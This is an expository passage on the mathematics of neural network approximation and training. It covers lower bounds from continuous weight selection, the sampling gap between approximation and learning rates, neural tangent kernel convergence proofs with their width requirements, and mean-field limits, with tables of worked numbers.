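If the weights are bounded and the steepness of the second map is at most γ, a lower bound holds even if the first map jumps. DeVore and colleagues prove this by counting, as the 2¹⁰⁰ functions above illustrate. If the error is at most a third of 0.02, the outputs for any two of these functions are at least 0.0067 apart, so their weights must be at least 0.0067/γ apart. At most (1 + 300γ)^W settings of W weights between −1 and 1 can be that far apart, so (1 + 300γ)^W must be at least 2¹⁰⁰. This requires at least 13 weights if γ = 1, and a γ of at least 4 × 10²⁷ if there is only one weight.

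The same count shows how deep networks can beat the ordinary rate with bounded weights. DeVore and colleagues prove that the second map of a ReLU network is Lipschitz if the weights are bounded, but their estimate of γ grows by a constant factor with every layer, so the logarithm of γ can grow in proportion to the depth L. Up to logarithms, the count then only requires W × L to be at least about ε^(−d/s). In a network of fixed width, L is proportional to W, so the count allows the rate 2s/d.

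If the weights are rounded to finitely many binary digits, they can take only finitely many values, so the first map has to jump and the 1989 theorem no longer applies. But with a fixed number of digits per weight the rate is still s/d, because the weights together must hold enough digits to describe the target. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk report that this remains true when the number of digits per weight grows like the logarithm of 1/ε, and they work out how many digits each storing weight needs for the faster rates. The numbers below are for one input, s = 1 and an error of one in a million, leaving out constants and logarithms.

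| Approximation rate p | Weights | Digits per storing weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The network in each row stores a million binary digits in total. If each weight is a standard 32-bit number, with 24 digits of precision, the network needs at least 42,000 weights, whatever its depth.

### Training as a continuous map

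Training is also a way of choosing weights, so the theorem can apply to it. If the activation is smooth and the starting weights, step sizes and number of steps are fixed, the final weights depend continuously on the target. This is because the target enters the gradient of the population loss only through the difference between output and target, which is multiplied by the derivatives of the output and averaged over the inputs. The gradient therefore varies continuously with both the weights and the target, and each training step preserves this continuity.

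*Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow* (Yarotsky, 2024) applies this continuity to gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, there are again two different targets that have the same weights at any given time. If we use Siegel's mixtures of bumps as the targets, we can infer a bound on the rate. For any fixed starting weights and any W, some function in the smoothness class leaves the trained network with a root-mean-square error of at least a constant times W^(−s/d).

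Training for longer doesn't help, because at least one target on the sphere of mixtures stays above the bound forever. The loss never rises under gradient flow, so if every target eventually got below the bound, there would be a time at which all of them were below it. The bound rules this out at every time.

Yarotsky's own theorems concern exact fits by networks with fewer weights than samples. The correct outputs at n samples form a list of n numbers. If the number of weights W is less than n, every list has others arbitrarily close to it that gradient flow from a fixed start never fits. Under a mild condition on the derivatives at the start, there is also a ball of lists that gradient flow can't even approach, because a barrier in the loss traps the weights near the start. But for any probability distribution over the lists, some model with only two weights learns a randomly drawn list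 with probability as close to 1 as desired. Yarotsky builds this artificial model from an infinite hierarchy of nested boxes. One weight would not be enough, because gradient flow moves it in only one direction and the output can only follow a single curve.

The two-weight model shows that a worst-case bound can reveal little about typical targets. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* that the 1989 theorem leaves open whether most functions of practical interest allow both a continuous choice of weights and the faster rate. The theorem does not limit the rate for a single target, because a map that always returns the same weights is continuous. For example, the error of the tent construction for x² falls exponentially with depth without any jump in the weights.

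The inference about training also assumes that training starts from fixed weights. Each random start gives a different continuous map from targets to trained weights, with its own bad targets, so a function approximated poorly from one start may be approximated well from another. Keeping the best of several runs, or stopping when the loss falls below a threshold, can make the final weights jump as the target changes. In a ReLU network, the gradient of the training loss changes abruptly when a kink crosses a sample, so two nearly identical targets can end up with different weights.

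### When there is no best network

So far the weights have had a definite destination, but a network of fixed size may have no best setting. Take a target that is 0 for x below 1/2 and 1 above it. No ReLU network can match the jump because, as Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues (2019), in *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks*, point out, its output is always continuous. But two units can come as close as we like in mean squared error. With kinks a distance δ apart on either side of 1/2 and slopes 1/δ and −1/δ, they form a steep ramp from 0 to 1. The population loss is δ/12, which goes to zero as δ shrinks, while the slopes grow without limit. (Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk use the same pair of units to imitate the rounding step in bit extraction.)

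Smooth targets can have the same problem if the activation is smooth. For the logistic sigmoid σ, two units with outgoing weights 1/δ and −1/δ can compute (σ(x + δ) − σ(x))/δ. As δ shrinks, this approaches the slope of σ, a smooth bell-shaped curve that no finite number of sigmoid units reproduces exactly. In such cases the approximation error is a limit that no weights attain, so f* in the error decomposition has to be a network whose loss is very close to that limit.

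During training, the loss can then keep falling while the weights grow forever, but they can't grow quickly. Yarotsky shows that under gradient flow the squared distance the weights have moved by time t is at most t times the initial loss. For the jump, with all weights starting near zero, the initial loss is 1/2, so the squares of the weights add up to at most about t/2. The slope of a network with one hidden layer is at most half that sum, or t/4. Any function whose slope is at most A has a loss of at least 1/(12A) on this target, so the loss at time t is at least about 1/(3t), however many units the network has. Reaching a loss of 0.0001 therefore takes until t is more than 3,300, or about 330,000 steps of size 0.01.

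A cap on the size of the weights guarantees that a best network exists, because a continuous loss attains its minimum on a closed and bounded set, but it also raises the approximation error. If the cap limits the slope to 100, for example, the loss on the jump can't go below 1/1200, or about 0.0008.

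## What finitely many samples can recover

The methods so far choose weights using the whole target, but in practice training uses only its values at n samples. A cap on the size of the weights then also matters because it limits how much the network's output can change between two samples.

Suppose all we know about a target is that small networks approximate it well. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, study how fast any algorithm can learn such a target from its values at n points. They prove that the number of samples may have to grow far faster than the number of weights. Ben Adcock and Nick Dexter had already seen such a gap in experiments and named it.

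### Two rates for one class

The class of target functions is defined by a rate α, a number of layers K (counting the output layer, so K = 4 means three hidden layers) and a cap on the size of the weights. A function on the d-dimensional unit cube belongs to the class if, for every W, some K-layer ReLU network that respects the cap and has at most W non-zero weights comes within W^(−α) of it everywhere. The approximation rate α is therefore an assumption about the target.

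An algorithm here is any procedure that picks n points, receives the target's exact values there and outputs a function. The output need not be a neural network, and the algorithm may use unlimited computing time. The sampling rate β is the largest exponent for which some algorithm keeps the error below a constant times n^(−β) for every function in the class. If finding W weights took about W samples, β would equal α.

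For the maximum error, a fixed cap on the weights and K of at least 3, Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that

β = (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊K/2⌋),

where ⌊K/2⌋ is K/2 rounded down. If the cap may grow like W^θ, the denominator gains a term θK. However large α is, β stays below 1/d.

Take d = 5, α = 2, K = 4 and weights of size at most 1. Then β = (1/5) × (2/4) = 0.1. With all constants set to 1, four weights are enough to represent the target with an error below 0.1, but finding such an approximation takes about 10¹⁰ samples. Here is what it takes to make the error ten times smaller, for this and some other cases with d = 5:

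| Class | β | Factor in weights | Factor in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2, four layers, fixed cap | 0.1 | 3.2 | 10¹⁰ |
| α = 2, ten layers, fixed cap | 0.057 | 3.2 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| α = 2, four layers, cap growing like W | 0.05 | 3.2 | 10²⁰ |
| α = 10, four layers, fixed cap | 0.167 | 1.3 | 10⁶ |
| α = 2, no limit on layers | 0 | 3.2 | more than any fixed factor |

More layers and larger weights make the class bigger and therefore harder to learn. The last row covers the fastest approximation rates for smoothness classes, and these rates need a depth that grows with W.

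### A spike between the samples

A small network can produce a narrow spike. With d inputs, it adds up d tents, one for each coordinate, each of height 1 and half-width 1/M, then subtracts d − 1 and replaces negative values by zero. The result is 1 at the centre. Outside a small cube it is 0, because at least one tent is zero and the others are at most 1. For d = 5 this takes 16 hidden units and 47 non-zero weights, however narrow the spike is.

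Some of those weights have size M, so if weight size is capped, a narrow spike needs more weights. With weights of size at most 1, a network can still produce a steep slope by copying a value into many units and adding the copies. Four layers allow it to do this about twice, so W weights give a slope of order W². A spike of height h and half-width 1/M has slope hM, so it needs W² to be about hM. Any network with fewer weights may have to approximate the spike by zero, with error h, so the spike belongs to the class only if h is at most about W^(−2). Together, these conditions give M = W⁴ and h = M^(−1/2).

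If we cut the cube into at least 2n equal cells, the n samples leave at least n cells empty. A spike with M of order n^(1/5) fits into any empty cell, and its height h is of order n^(−1/10). The upward spike, the downward spike and the zero function are all 0 at every sample, so the algorithm outputs the same function for all three. The two spikes differ by 2h at the tip, so, as in the proof about continuous weights, the error on at least one of them is at least h.

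Choosing the samples at random doesn't help, because any given set of n points will still miss a spike in a random cell at least half the time. Choosing each sample based on earlier values doesn't help either, because as long as every value is zero, the algorithm continues exactly as it would for the zero function.

The lower bound can't be improved, because sampling on a regular grid achieves the rate β. The algorithm picks any function in the class that agrees with the samples and outputs a network of W weights close to it. Another network of W weights lies close to the true target. The two networks nearly agree on the grid, and since both have limited slopes, they can't differ much between grid points.

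Polynomials have no such gap. A one-variable polynomial of degree below n that is zero at n points is zero everywhere, so n samples determine it. A ReLU network can be zero on almost the whole cube and still have a spike. Grohs and Voigtlaender point out that functions of smoothness s are almost the same as those that polynomials of degree N approximate to within N^(−s). Such polynomials have about N^d coefficients, and about N^d samples are enough to find a good one, so the rate is s/d for both coefficients and samples. With d = 5 and s = 2, reducing the error tenfold takes about 316 times as many of each. Bounded second derivatives limit a spike of half-width 1/M to a height of order M^(−2), whereas the network class allows M^(−1/2).

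Up to logarithmic factors, W bits are enough to specify any member of the network class to within W^(−α). But a sample value of zero rules out only a spike near that sample, so sampling is an inefficient way to obtain those bits.

### Average error

Many applications only need a small average error. A spike that fits between n samples fills about 1/n of the cube, so its root-mean-square size is about its height divided by √n. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, turn this into a bound for a whole family of errors. Raise the size of the error to the power q, average over the cube and take the q-th root. For q = 2 this is the root-mean-square error, and as q grows it approaches the maximum error. With weights of size at most 1, they prove that

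β ≤ 1/q + (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊K/2⌋).

A single spike has a random position and a random sign. For any n samples, the chance that none lies inside the spike is at least one half.

In the worked case, the upper bound on β for root-mean-square error is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, down from Grohs and Voigtlaender's earlier bound of 1. They also prove that β is at least 1/(2 + 2/α), which is 1/3 here. So making the root-mean-square error ten times smaller takes between about 46 and 1,000 times as many samples. It remains open whether the new upper bound is sharp.

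The guarantee of 1/3 comes from a counting argument. At any given accuracy, a finite list of functions covers the class. A function on the list that differs substantially from the target on average is unlikely to agree with it at many random samples. Although the list is long, taking more samples makes it less likely that any such function matches the target on the samples.

The 2025 paper also covers neural operators, networks whose input is a function, such as the temperature at every point of a rod. A common design reduces the input function to d numbers and passes them to an ordinary network. Since d can be arbitrarily large, the second term of the bound disappears. For root-mean-square error, β is then at most 1/2, the rate at which an opinion poll becomes more accurate as more people are polled. For the maximum error, β is 0.

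For a smaller class, the gap in average error between sampling and approximation can nearly vanish. *$L^p$ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space* (Voigtlaender, 2022) shows that, for Barron's class of functions built from waves, the best sampling rate for root-mean-square error is 1/2 + 1/d up to logarithms. This is about the same as the approximation rate of one hidden layer. The paper's method looks for a short list of waves that matches the samples, without using a network. Methods whose output depends linearly on the sample values, such as joining the samples with straight lines, are much slower in high dimensions. For the maximum error, the best rate for any method is only 1/d.

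### Counts with explicit constants

The constants in the 2021 theorem are too weak to settle the 10¹⁰ example. For d = 5, α = 2 and four layers, the proof uses spikes less than 1/72,900 high, so it doesn't exclude an error of 0.1 with far fewer samples. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, call the earlier result purely asymptotic and prove a version with explicit numbers. Their targets are themselves ReLU networks, with K layers, width up to 3d and weights of size at most c. To guarantee a maximum error of 1/1024 for all of them, any algorithm needs at least

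2^d · c^(dK) · (3d)^(d(K−2))

samples. For d = 5, K = 4 and c = 1, the largest of these networks has 586 weights, and the bound is about 1.8 × 10¹³ samples. That accuracy is a strict demand, since such a network can output values up to about 20,000. For an error of 0.1, the same theorem requires only about 1,600 samples.

Berner and colleagues also trained student networks on teacher networks with random weights, in 8,640 runs with one or three inputs and between 100 and 100,000 samples. The maximum error was clearly larger than the average errors, and with one input it seemed to stop improving as the samples increased. In one run with 100 samples, the maximum error was 0.0027 and the root-mean-square error 0.00039, because the teacher had spikes that no sample fell on, even though nobody had designed it to have them. With so few inputs, the runs can't show how the number of samples needed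 grows with dimension.

Changing the architecture hasn't removed the problem. *The sampling complexity of learning invertible residual neural networks* (Li, Grohs and Petersen, 2024) studies networks in which each block adds a correction to its input, and makes them invertible by requiring each correction to have a slope below 1. This limits a spike of half-width 1/M to a height of about 1/(3dM), but the number of samples needed for a given maximum error still grows exponentially with d. The same holds for a convolutional version. *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces* (2023) extends the 2021 results to the activation max(0, t)².

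### Ordinary targets and ordinary training

These lower bounds apply to every algorithm that uses point values, so they apply to gradient descent with any width, starting weights or stopping rule. Grohs and Voigtlaender add that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, doesn't remove the gap. If the target is a spike that misses every sample point, a network that outputs zero everywhere has zero training loss. The approximation error is small and the optimisation error is zero, so the failure is due to estimation error.

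But the bounds concern the worst member of a very large class. If depth is unlimited, the tent construction shows that the class contains some fixed multiple of x² for every α, and β is 0 for that class. Yet joining n equally spaced samples of x² with straight lines gives an error that falls like 1/n². This faster rate is possible because knowing that the target has a bounded second derivative rules out tall spikes. Berner and colleagues make a similar point about targets that polynomials approximate well. One could fit a polynomial first and then write it as a network, though people don't normally train networks in anything like this way. They leave open whether hard targets are typical of the class or rare.

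Enough samples also don't guarantee that training succeeds. The positive results use methods that search among all functions in the class that match the data, and Grohs and Voigtlaender stress that this doesn't imply an efficient algorithm. Berner and colleagues cite a result by Sitan Chen and others on ReLU networks of constant depth and polynomial size. If certain cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can learn all such networks to a small squared error from noise-free values, even though polynomially many samples contain enough information to do so.

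## How extra width makes training provable

The cryptographic result concerns predicting a target at new inputs. Fitting the training samples is easier if the network is wide enough. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018), Du, Zhai and colleagues proved that gradient descent from random weights brings the training loss of a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer to zero, even though the loss isn't bowl-shaped. Their proof uses the chain rule, eigenvalues and elementary probability, and many later proofs follow the same plan.

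### The error equation

The network computes

f(x) = (1/√m) · [a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₘ·max(0, wₘ·x)].

Each wᵣ is a list of d incoming weights, initially drawn at random from a normal distribution. Each outgoing weight aᵣ is set to +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. There are no biases, and every input has length 1. The error on sample i is eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, and E is the sum of the squared errors, which is n times the training loss. The argument below uses gradient flow on E/2.

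1. Each weight θ changes at the rate dθ/dt = −Σⱼ eⱼ · ∂f(xⱼ)/∂θ.
2. By the chain rule, the errors change at the rate deᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ eⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ is the sum over all weights θ of ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θ · ∂f(xⱼ)/∂θ. The n × n matrix H is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) at the samples. Here Hᵢⱼ equals xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of units that are switched on at both samples.
3. If the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least λ, then dE/dt = −2 Σ eᵢHᵢⱼeⱼ ≤ −2λE, so E(t) ≤ e^(−2λt) · E(0). The errors decay exponentially.
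4. The incoming weights of one unit move at a speed of at most √(nE/m). Since √E shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt), they travel a total distance R of at most √(nE(0)/m)/λ. E(0) is of order n, so R is of order n/(λ√m), which is tiny in a wide network.
5. H changes only when a unit switches on or off at some sample. A unit that moves by at most R can do this at xᵢ only if wᵣ·xᵢ started within R of zero, which has a probability of at most 0.8R. On average each entry of H therefore changes by at most 1.6R, and the changes in all n² entries add up to at most 1.6n²R. No eigenvalue can change by more than that total.

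Steps 3 and 4 assume that the smallest eigenvalue of H stays large, and step 5 uses them to show that it does. To avoid this circularity, let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue at infinite width. A network with about n² log n/λ₀² units starts with a smallest eigenvalue of at least ¾λ₀. Until the eigenvalue first drops to ½λ₀, steps 3 and 4 hold with λ = ½λ₀, so step 5 limits the change in H up to that moment to the order of n³/(λ₀√m). If m is large enough to make this less than ¼λ₀, the eigenvalue can never drop to ½λ₀. This requires a width of order n⁶/λ₀⁴. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, Du and colleagues need a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). Their theorem also holds for ordinary gradient descent with steps of order λ₀/n².

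λ₀ is positive as long as no two inputs lie on the same line through the origin, but it can be small. For two inputs at an angle of 60 degrees, the infinite-width matrix has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. The sum of the two errors decays like e^(−2t/3) and their difference like e^(−t/3). At 10 degrees the eigenvalues are 0.965 and 0.035. The network then takes about 28 times as long to shrink the difference as the sum, because it has to give different outputs for nearly equal inputs.

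### How much width the proofs need

The first proofs for deep networks needed far more width. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) reports that proofs by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Difan Zou and their colleagues required a width of order n³⁰L³⁰ for ReLU networks with L layers. For smooth activations, the required width was n⁴ times a factor that grows exponentially with L.

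Du and Hu's theorem concerns networks without activations, which can compute only linear functions at any width. If each of the L layers has width 1, the output is initially the input times a product of L random numbers. With 50 layers, the product and the gradients typically start at about 10⁻¹⁴. Ohad Shamir proved that gradient descent then needs a number of steps exponential in L. Du and Hu proved that a width roughly proportional to L is enough for fast training. Width can therefore help training even when it doesn't let the network represent more functions.

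Later proofs lowered the requirement. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi showed that more than n² weights are enough for a network with one hidden layer. For classification, where only the sign of the output matters, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) need a width that grows only like a power of log n (*Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*). Their bound also grows as 1/γ⁸, where γ is the margin by which the infinite-width kernel can separate the two classes. For random labels, the margin can be as small as about 1/√n, which makes the bound of order n⁴ again. Even at the largest possible margin, 1/2, the bound is more than a billion units for 1,000 samples and only about a third larger for a million.

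Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, need only about log n units for n samples if the input dimension d is at least of order n². Random inputs are then nearly perpendicular, so fitting one sample hardly disturbs the others. Each sample only needs one unit that is switched on there and has an outgoing weight of the right sign. A random unit has a one in four chance of this, so the probability that all m units fail at a given sample is (3/4)^m. A multiple of log n units is therefore enough to cover all n samples. They also assume that each unit's outgoing weight starts at least as large as its incoming weights, so its sign never changes. They don't need the weights to stay near their starting values, so the result also holds outside the kernel regime. The network still has many weights, because each unit has d incoming weights.

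The requirements for 1,000 samples are roughly as follows, with unspecified constants set to 1. The Ji and Telgarsky row assumes a 10% failure probability and a 10% target error, and the last row assumes a 1% failure probability.

| Proof | Setting | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | one hidden layer | at least 10¹⁹ units |
| Allen-Zhu, Zou and colleagues | ten-layer ReLU network | 10¹²⁰ units per layer |
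| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | one hidden layer | 10⁶ weights |
| Ji and Telgarsky | classification, largest margin | 10⁹ units |
| Dana and colleagues | 10⁶ inputs, nearly perpendicular samples | 93 units, 9 × 10⁷ weights |

Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, studies training outside the kernel regime for a broad family of networks that includes transformers. From almost every starting point, gradient descent comes close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Every stationary point has the lowest possible loss, except possibly those in a set of weights with volume zero. The proof allows ordinary step sizes and requires only one block of the network to be wider than the number of samples times the dimension. But a point near a stationary point can still have a high loss, so the guarantee is weaker than exponential decay of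 the loss to zero.

### Where the proof breaks in a smaller network

Step 3 fails when the network has fewer weights than samples. In step 2, H is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per weight, so its rank is at most W. If W is less than n, some combination of the errors has eigenvalue zero, whatever the weights are. Step 3 then proves only that E doesn't rise.

A model with a single weight, f(x) = wx, cannot fit the two samples x = 1 and x = 2 if the correct output for both is 1. H, the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the model's outputs on the samples, has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) and eigenvalues 5 and 0. The errors are w − 1 and 2w − 1, so twice the first minus the second, the combination that corresponds to the eigenvalue 0, is −1 for every w. Training removes the rest of the error and stops at w = 0.6, where the errors are −0.4 and 0.2.

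The number of weights in a ReLU network overstates the rank H can reach, because some of the weights are redundant. In the eight-unit network with one input, each unit has three weights but only two independent derivatives. Adding the derivative for b₀ gives H a rank of at most 17, so its smallest eigenvalue is already zero for 18 samples, although the network has 25 weights.

If H has a zero eigenvalue, the proof fails, but training doesn't necessarily stop. In a nonlinear network, H changes as the weights move, so training may later be able to reduce a combination of errors that it can't reduce now. The proof for wide networks relies on H staying nearly constant.

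With infinitely many samples, even infinite width does not give the population loss a single exponential rate of decay that holds for all targets. The training loss is an average over n samples, so the matrix that governs its decay is H/n. Each diagonal entry of H is close to 1/2, the fraction of units switched on at that sample, so the n eigenvalues of H/n add up to about 1/2 and the smallest is at most about 1/(2n). In the limit of infinitely many samples, H/n becomes an operator on functions. Yang and Li (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, note that this operator is compact, so its eigenvalues tend to zero even at infinite width. The population loss may still shrink towards zero, but extending the kernel proof to it, as the next section does, requires assumptions about the target.

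### What a very wide network learns

If H stays constant, the differential equation has an exact solution that gives the output at every input, including those outside the sample. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel does stay constant in the limit of infinite width, for networks of any depth. Let K(x, x′) be this limiting kernel, and f₀ the network's output before training. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, works out that training ends at

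f(x) = f₀(x) + c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ),

with the coefficients cᵢ chosen so that f fits every sample exactly. Statisticians call this kernel regression. They normally pick the kernel by hand, but here the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights determine it.

This fit has the weights closest to the starting weights of all the linearised network's exact fits. By step 1, training changes the weights only along n directions, one for each sample's list of derivatives. Moving from this fit to another exact fit leaves the output at every sample unchanged, so the move is perpendicular to all n directions. By Pythagoras, any other exact fit is further from the start.

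For the network of Du and colleagues, the kernel of two inputs at angle θ is cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π). Suppose there is a single sample and the network's output there starts 1 too low. Training raises the output by 1 at the sample, by 1/3 at an input 60 degrees away, and not at all at 90 degrees. These proportions don't depend on the target. Part of the random starting function also remains between the samples, so networks with different starting weights agree on the samples but differ elsewhere.

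Jacot and colleagues showed that training removes the error fastest along the components with the largest eigenvalues, which are usually the smoothest. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenvalues can be calculated from the kernel's formula. Each row below is for an error shaped like a wave that repeats a given number of times around the circle. The times are for gradient flow on half the population loss.

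| Waves around the circle | Eigenvalue | Time to shrink to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0.101 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 37 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 82 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 4,400 |
| 3, 5, 7, … | 0 | never |

The last row comes from the missing biases. Since max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2, a ReLU network without biases is a linear function plus a function that has the same value at x and −x. A wave that repeats three times around the circle can't be written this way. Yang and Li add fixed extra features to the network, which makes all the eigenvalues positive. The difference in speed between the other rows is one reason to stop training early. If the samples are noisy, much of the noise lies in the slow components, which the network hasn't yet fitted at that point.

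Networks in this regime can still predict well. Given n noisy samples of a target of smoothness s with d inputs, the best possible population loss, beyond the part due to noise, falls like n^(−2s/(2s+d)). With d = 5 and s = 2, reducing this excess loss tenfold takes about 180 times as many samples. If the inputs lie on a surface of lower dimension, that dimension replaces d. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, describe deep networks trained by gradient descent that come arbitrarily close to this exponent, with a size polynomial in n. For deep ReLU networks, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that gradient descent matches the best rates of kernel methods with a width polynomial in n, d and the depth. The previous bound on the width grew exponentially with depth.

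But the hidden units contribute little to this success. In the proofs that Kohler and colleagues draw on, the relevant inner weights stay close to their random starting values, and training effectively uses the outgoing weights to select from many random features. For targets composed of simpler functions of a few variables each, they say it isn't known whether gradient descent can avoid the dependence on d unless the network or the number of steps grows exponentially with n. Finding the network with the lowest training loss would avoid it, but that search is infeasible in practice.

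A frozen kernel is particularly inefficient when the target depends on only one input direction. The kernel above depends only on the angle between two inputs, so it treats all directions alike. In 100 input dimensions, there are about 4.4 million independent polynomials of degree exactly 4 on the sphere, and all have the same eigenvalue. The kernel's eigenvalues add up to 1/2, so the one these polynomials share is at most about 10⁻⁷. So a degree-4 polynomial in a single direction is as slow to learn as any other of that degree, even though one well-placed group of units could represent it.

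### The mean-field limit

How far units move during training depends on the factor in front of the sum. Du and colleagues use 1/√m, while the other infinite-width theory, the mean-field limit, uses 1/m. Suppose a network has 10,000 units and training has to shift the output by 1. With 1/√m = 0.01, each unit's output has to change by only 0.01 on average. With 1/m = 0.0001, the average change has to be 1, which is about as large as a typical unit's output at the start. To change that much, the units have to rotate towards useful directions, which is called feature learning.

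With the factor 1/m, the network's output is an average over its units, so at infinite width it depends only on how the units are distributed. The squared loss is a convex function of that distribution, because mixing two distributions half and half averages their outputs, and the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors. Gradient flow can't use every mixture, because it moves units gradually and can't remove one here and create another there. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved in 2018 that if the starting distribution covers all directions and the flow converges, it still converges to the lowest possible loss.

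*Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the theorem gives neither a convergence rate nor a number of units. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) extends the theorem to smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU, and to a single attention layer, again assuming that the flow converges. *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (2026) proves a convergence rate in one case, for infinitely wide ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, when the target is itself an average over a continuous spread of units.

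A finite network starts with m units drawn at random from the starting distribution, so its mean squared distance from the infinite network is initially of order 1/m, for the same reason as in Barron's theorem. This gap can grow during training because moving one unit slightly changes the forces on all the others. The older bounds allow it to grow like e^t/m, up to constants in the exponent. By time 20 the exponential factor is almost 500 million, so the bound is uninformative for a network of ordinary size.

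Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, replaced the exponential with a polynomial for some targets that depend on one direction. Units start almost unaligned with that direction, and the time they need to find it grows like d^(k/2), where k is larger when the direction shows up more weakly in the initial gradient. For d = 100 and k = 4 this is about 10,000, which is too long for the older bounds to be useful. The paper proves that the finite network still follows the infinite one until it has learned the target. But the proof needs numbers of units and samples of order d raised to a multiple of k, so it doesn't show that a small network could do the same.

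*Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) proves a bound that holds for all times. The proof uses the fact that the forces that drive units apart weaken as the loss falls. The total growth of the gap depends on the integral of the square root of the loss over time, which is finite if the loss of the infinite network falls like t^(−c) with c greater than 2. Under some regularity conditions, the squared gap then stays below a power of d times m^(−c/6), or times 1/m if c is at least 6. With c = 3, halving the bound takes four times as many units. Under the same conditions, reaching a loss of ε requires numbers of units, samples and training steps that are polynomial in d/ε.

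This argument doesn't require the smallest eigenvalue of H to be positive, so it can apply to a network of fixed width trained on the population loss, where the kernel proof fails. It guarantees a small loss, not an exact fit. But the polynomial may be large, and the argument assumes that the infinite network's loss decays. In experiments with artificial targets, Glasgow and Bruna found that the loss often fell fast enough if the target was an average over a sufficiently smooth spread of units.

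### How well the limits describe finite networks

Experiments support the mechanism in the kernel theory. Du and colleagues trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions with random labels. In wider networks, the training loss fell faster, fewer units switched on or off, and the maximum distance moved by any unit was smaller. Jacot and colleagues found that wide networks behaved much like the infinite-width limit on points on a circle and on images of handwritten digits. Both studies scaled the output by 1/√m, as the theory assumes, so the experiments don't show that networks with other scalings are in the kernel regime.

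Dana and colleagues argue that networks in practice lie outside both limits, because they learn features and still fit their data with a large but finite number of units. Halverson objects to the frozen kernel because nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how it learns. The mean-field limit avoids this problem, but Suh and Cheng point out that its analysis is hard to extend to deep networks. Glasgow and colleagues add that, for most targets, nobody knows whether a mean-field network can learn them with a polynomial amount of computation.

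## Extending the kernel proof to networks smaller than their data

The proof for wide networks relies on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, but with infinitely many samples there is no smallest eigenvalue. Gentile and Welper instead assume that the target is smooth. Its fast-varying components are then small, so it matters less that training fits them slowly. This lets them prove that a network of finite width m, trained on the population loss, reaches an error that falls like a power of m. The exponent is tiny, and the steps of the proof show where it comes from.

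### One trained number per unit

The network has a single input x between −1 and 1 and computes

f(x) = (1/√m) · [a₁·max(0, x − θ₁) + … + aₘ·max(0, x − θₘ)].

Unit r has its kink at θᵣ. The kinks start at positions drawn uniformly at random from the interval, and gradient flow moves them. Each aᵣ is set to +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. Du and colleagues also froze the signs, but they trained the incoming weights. With one input and no biases, their network outputs 0 at x = 0 whatever its weights are, so Gentile and Welper trained the kinks instead. Gentile and Welper's network is about the simplest one whose loss isn't convex.

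Training lowers E, the integral of the squared error from −1 to 1, which is twice the population loss. With infinitely many samples, the network is under-parametrised relative to both the samples and any curved target.

The error equation is the one from the previous section with integrals in place of sums. Moving a kink slightly shifts the output by the same amount everywhere to its right. The kernel at two inputs x and y is therefore the fraction of kinks to the left of both, which averages (1 + min(x, y))/2 at the start. Applying this kernel to a function means integrating it twice and halving the result. The eigenfunctions are the functions that survive this unchanged except for a factor, and those are sine waves. They are 0 at x = −1, where every unit is off, and flat at x = 1. A wave of frequency ω has the eigenvalue 1/(2ω²). (Gentile and Welper's lemma has 2/ω², a slip that affects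 only constants.)

The table gives the time gradient flow on E/2 needs to shrink an error shaped like one of these waves, if the kernel keeps its average value.

| Waves on the interval | Eigenvalue | Time to shrink to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.81 | 5.7 |
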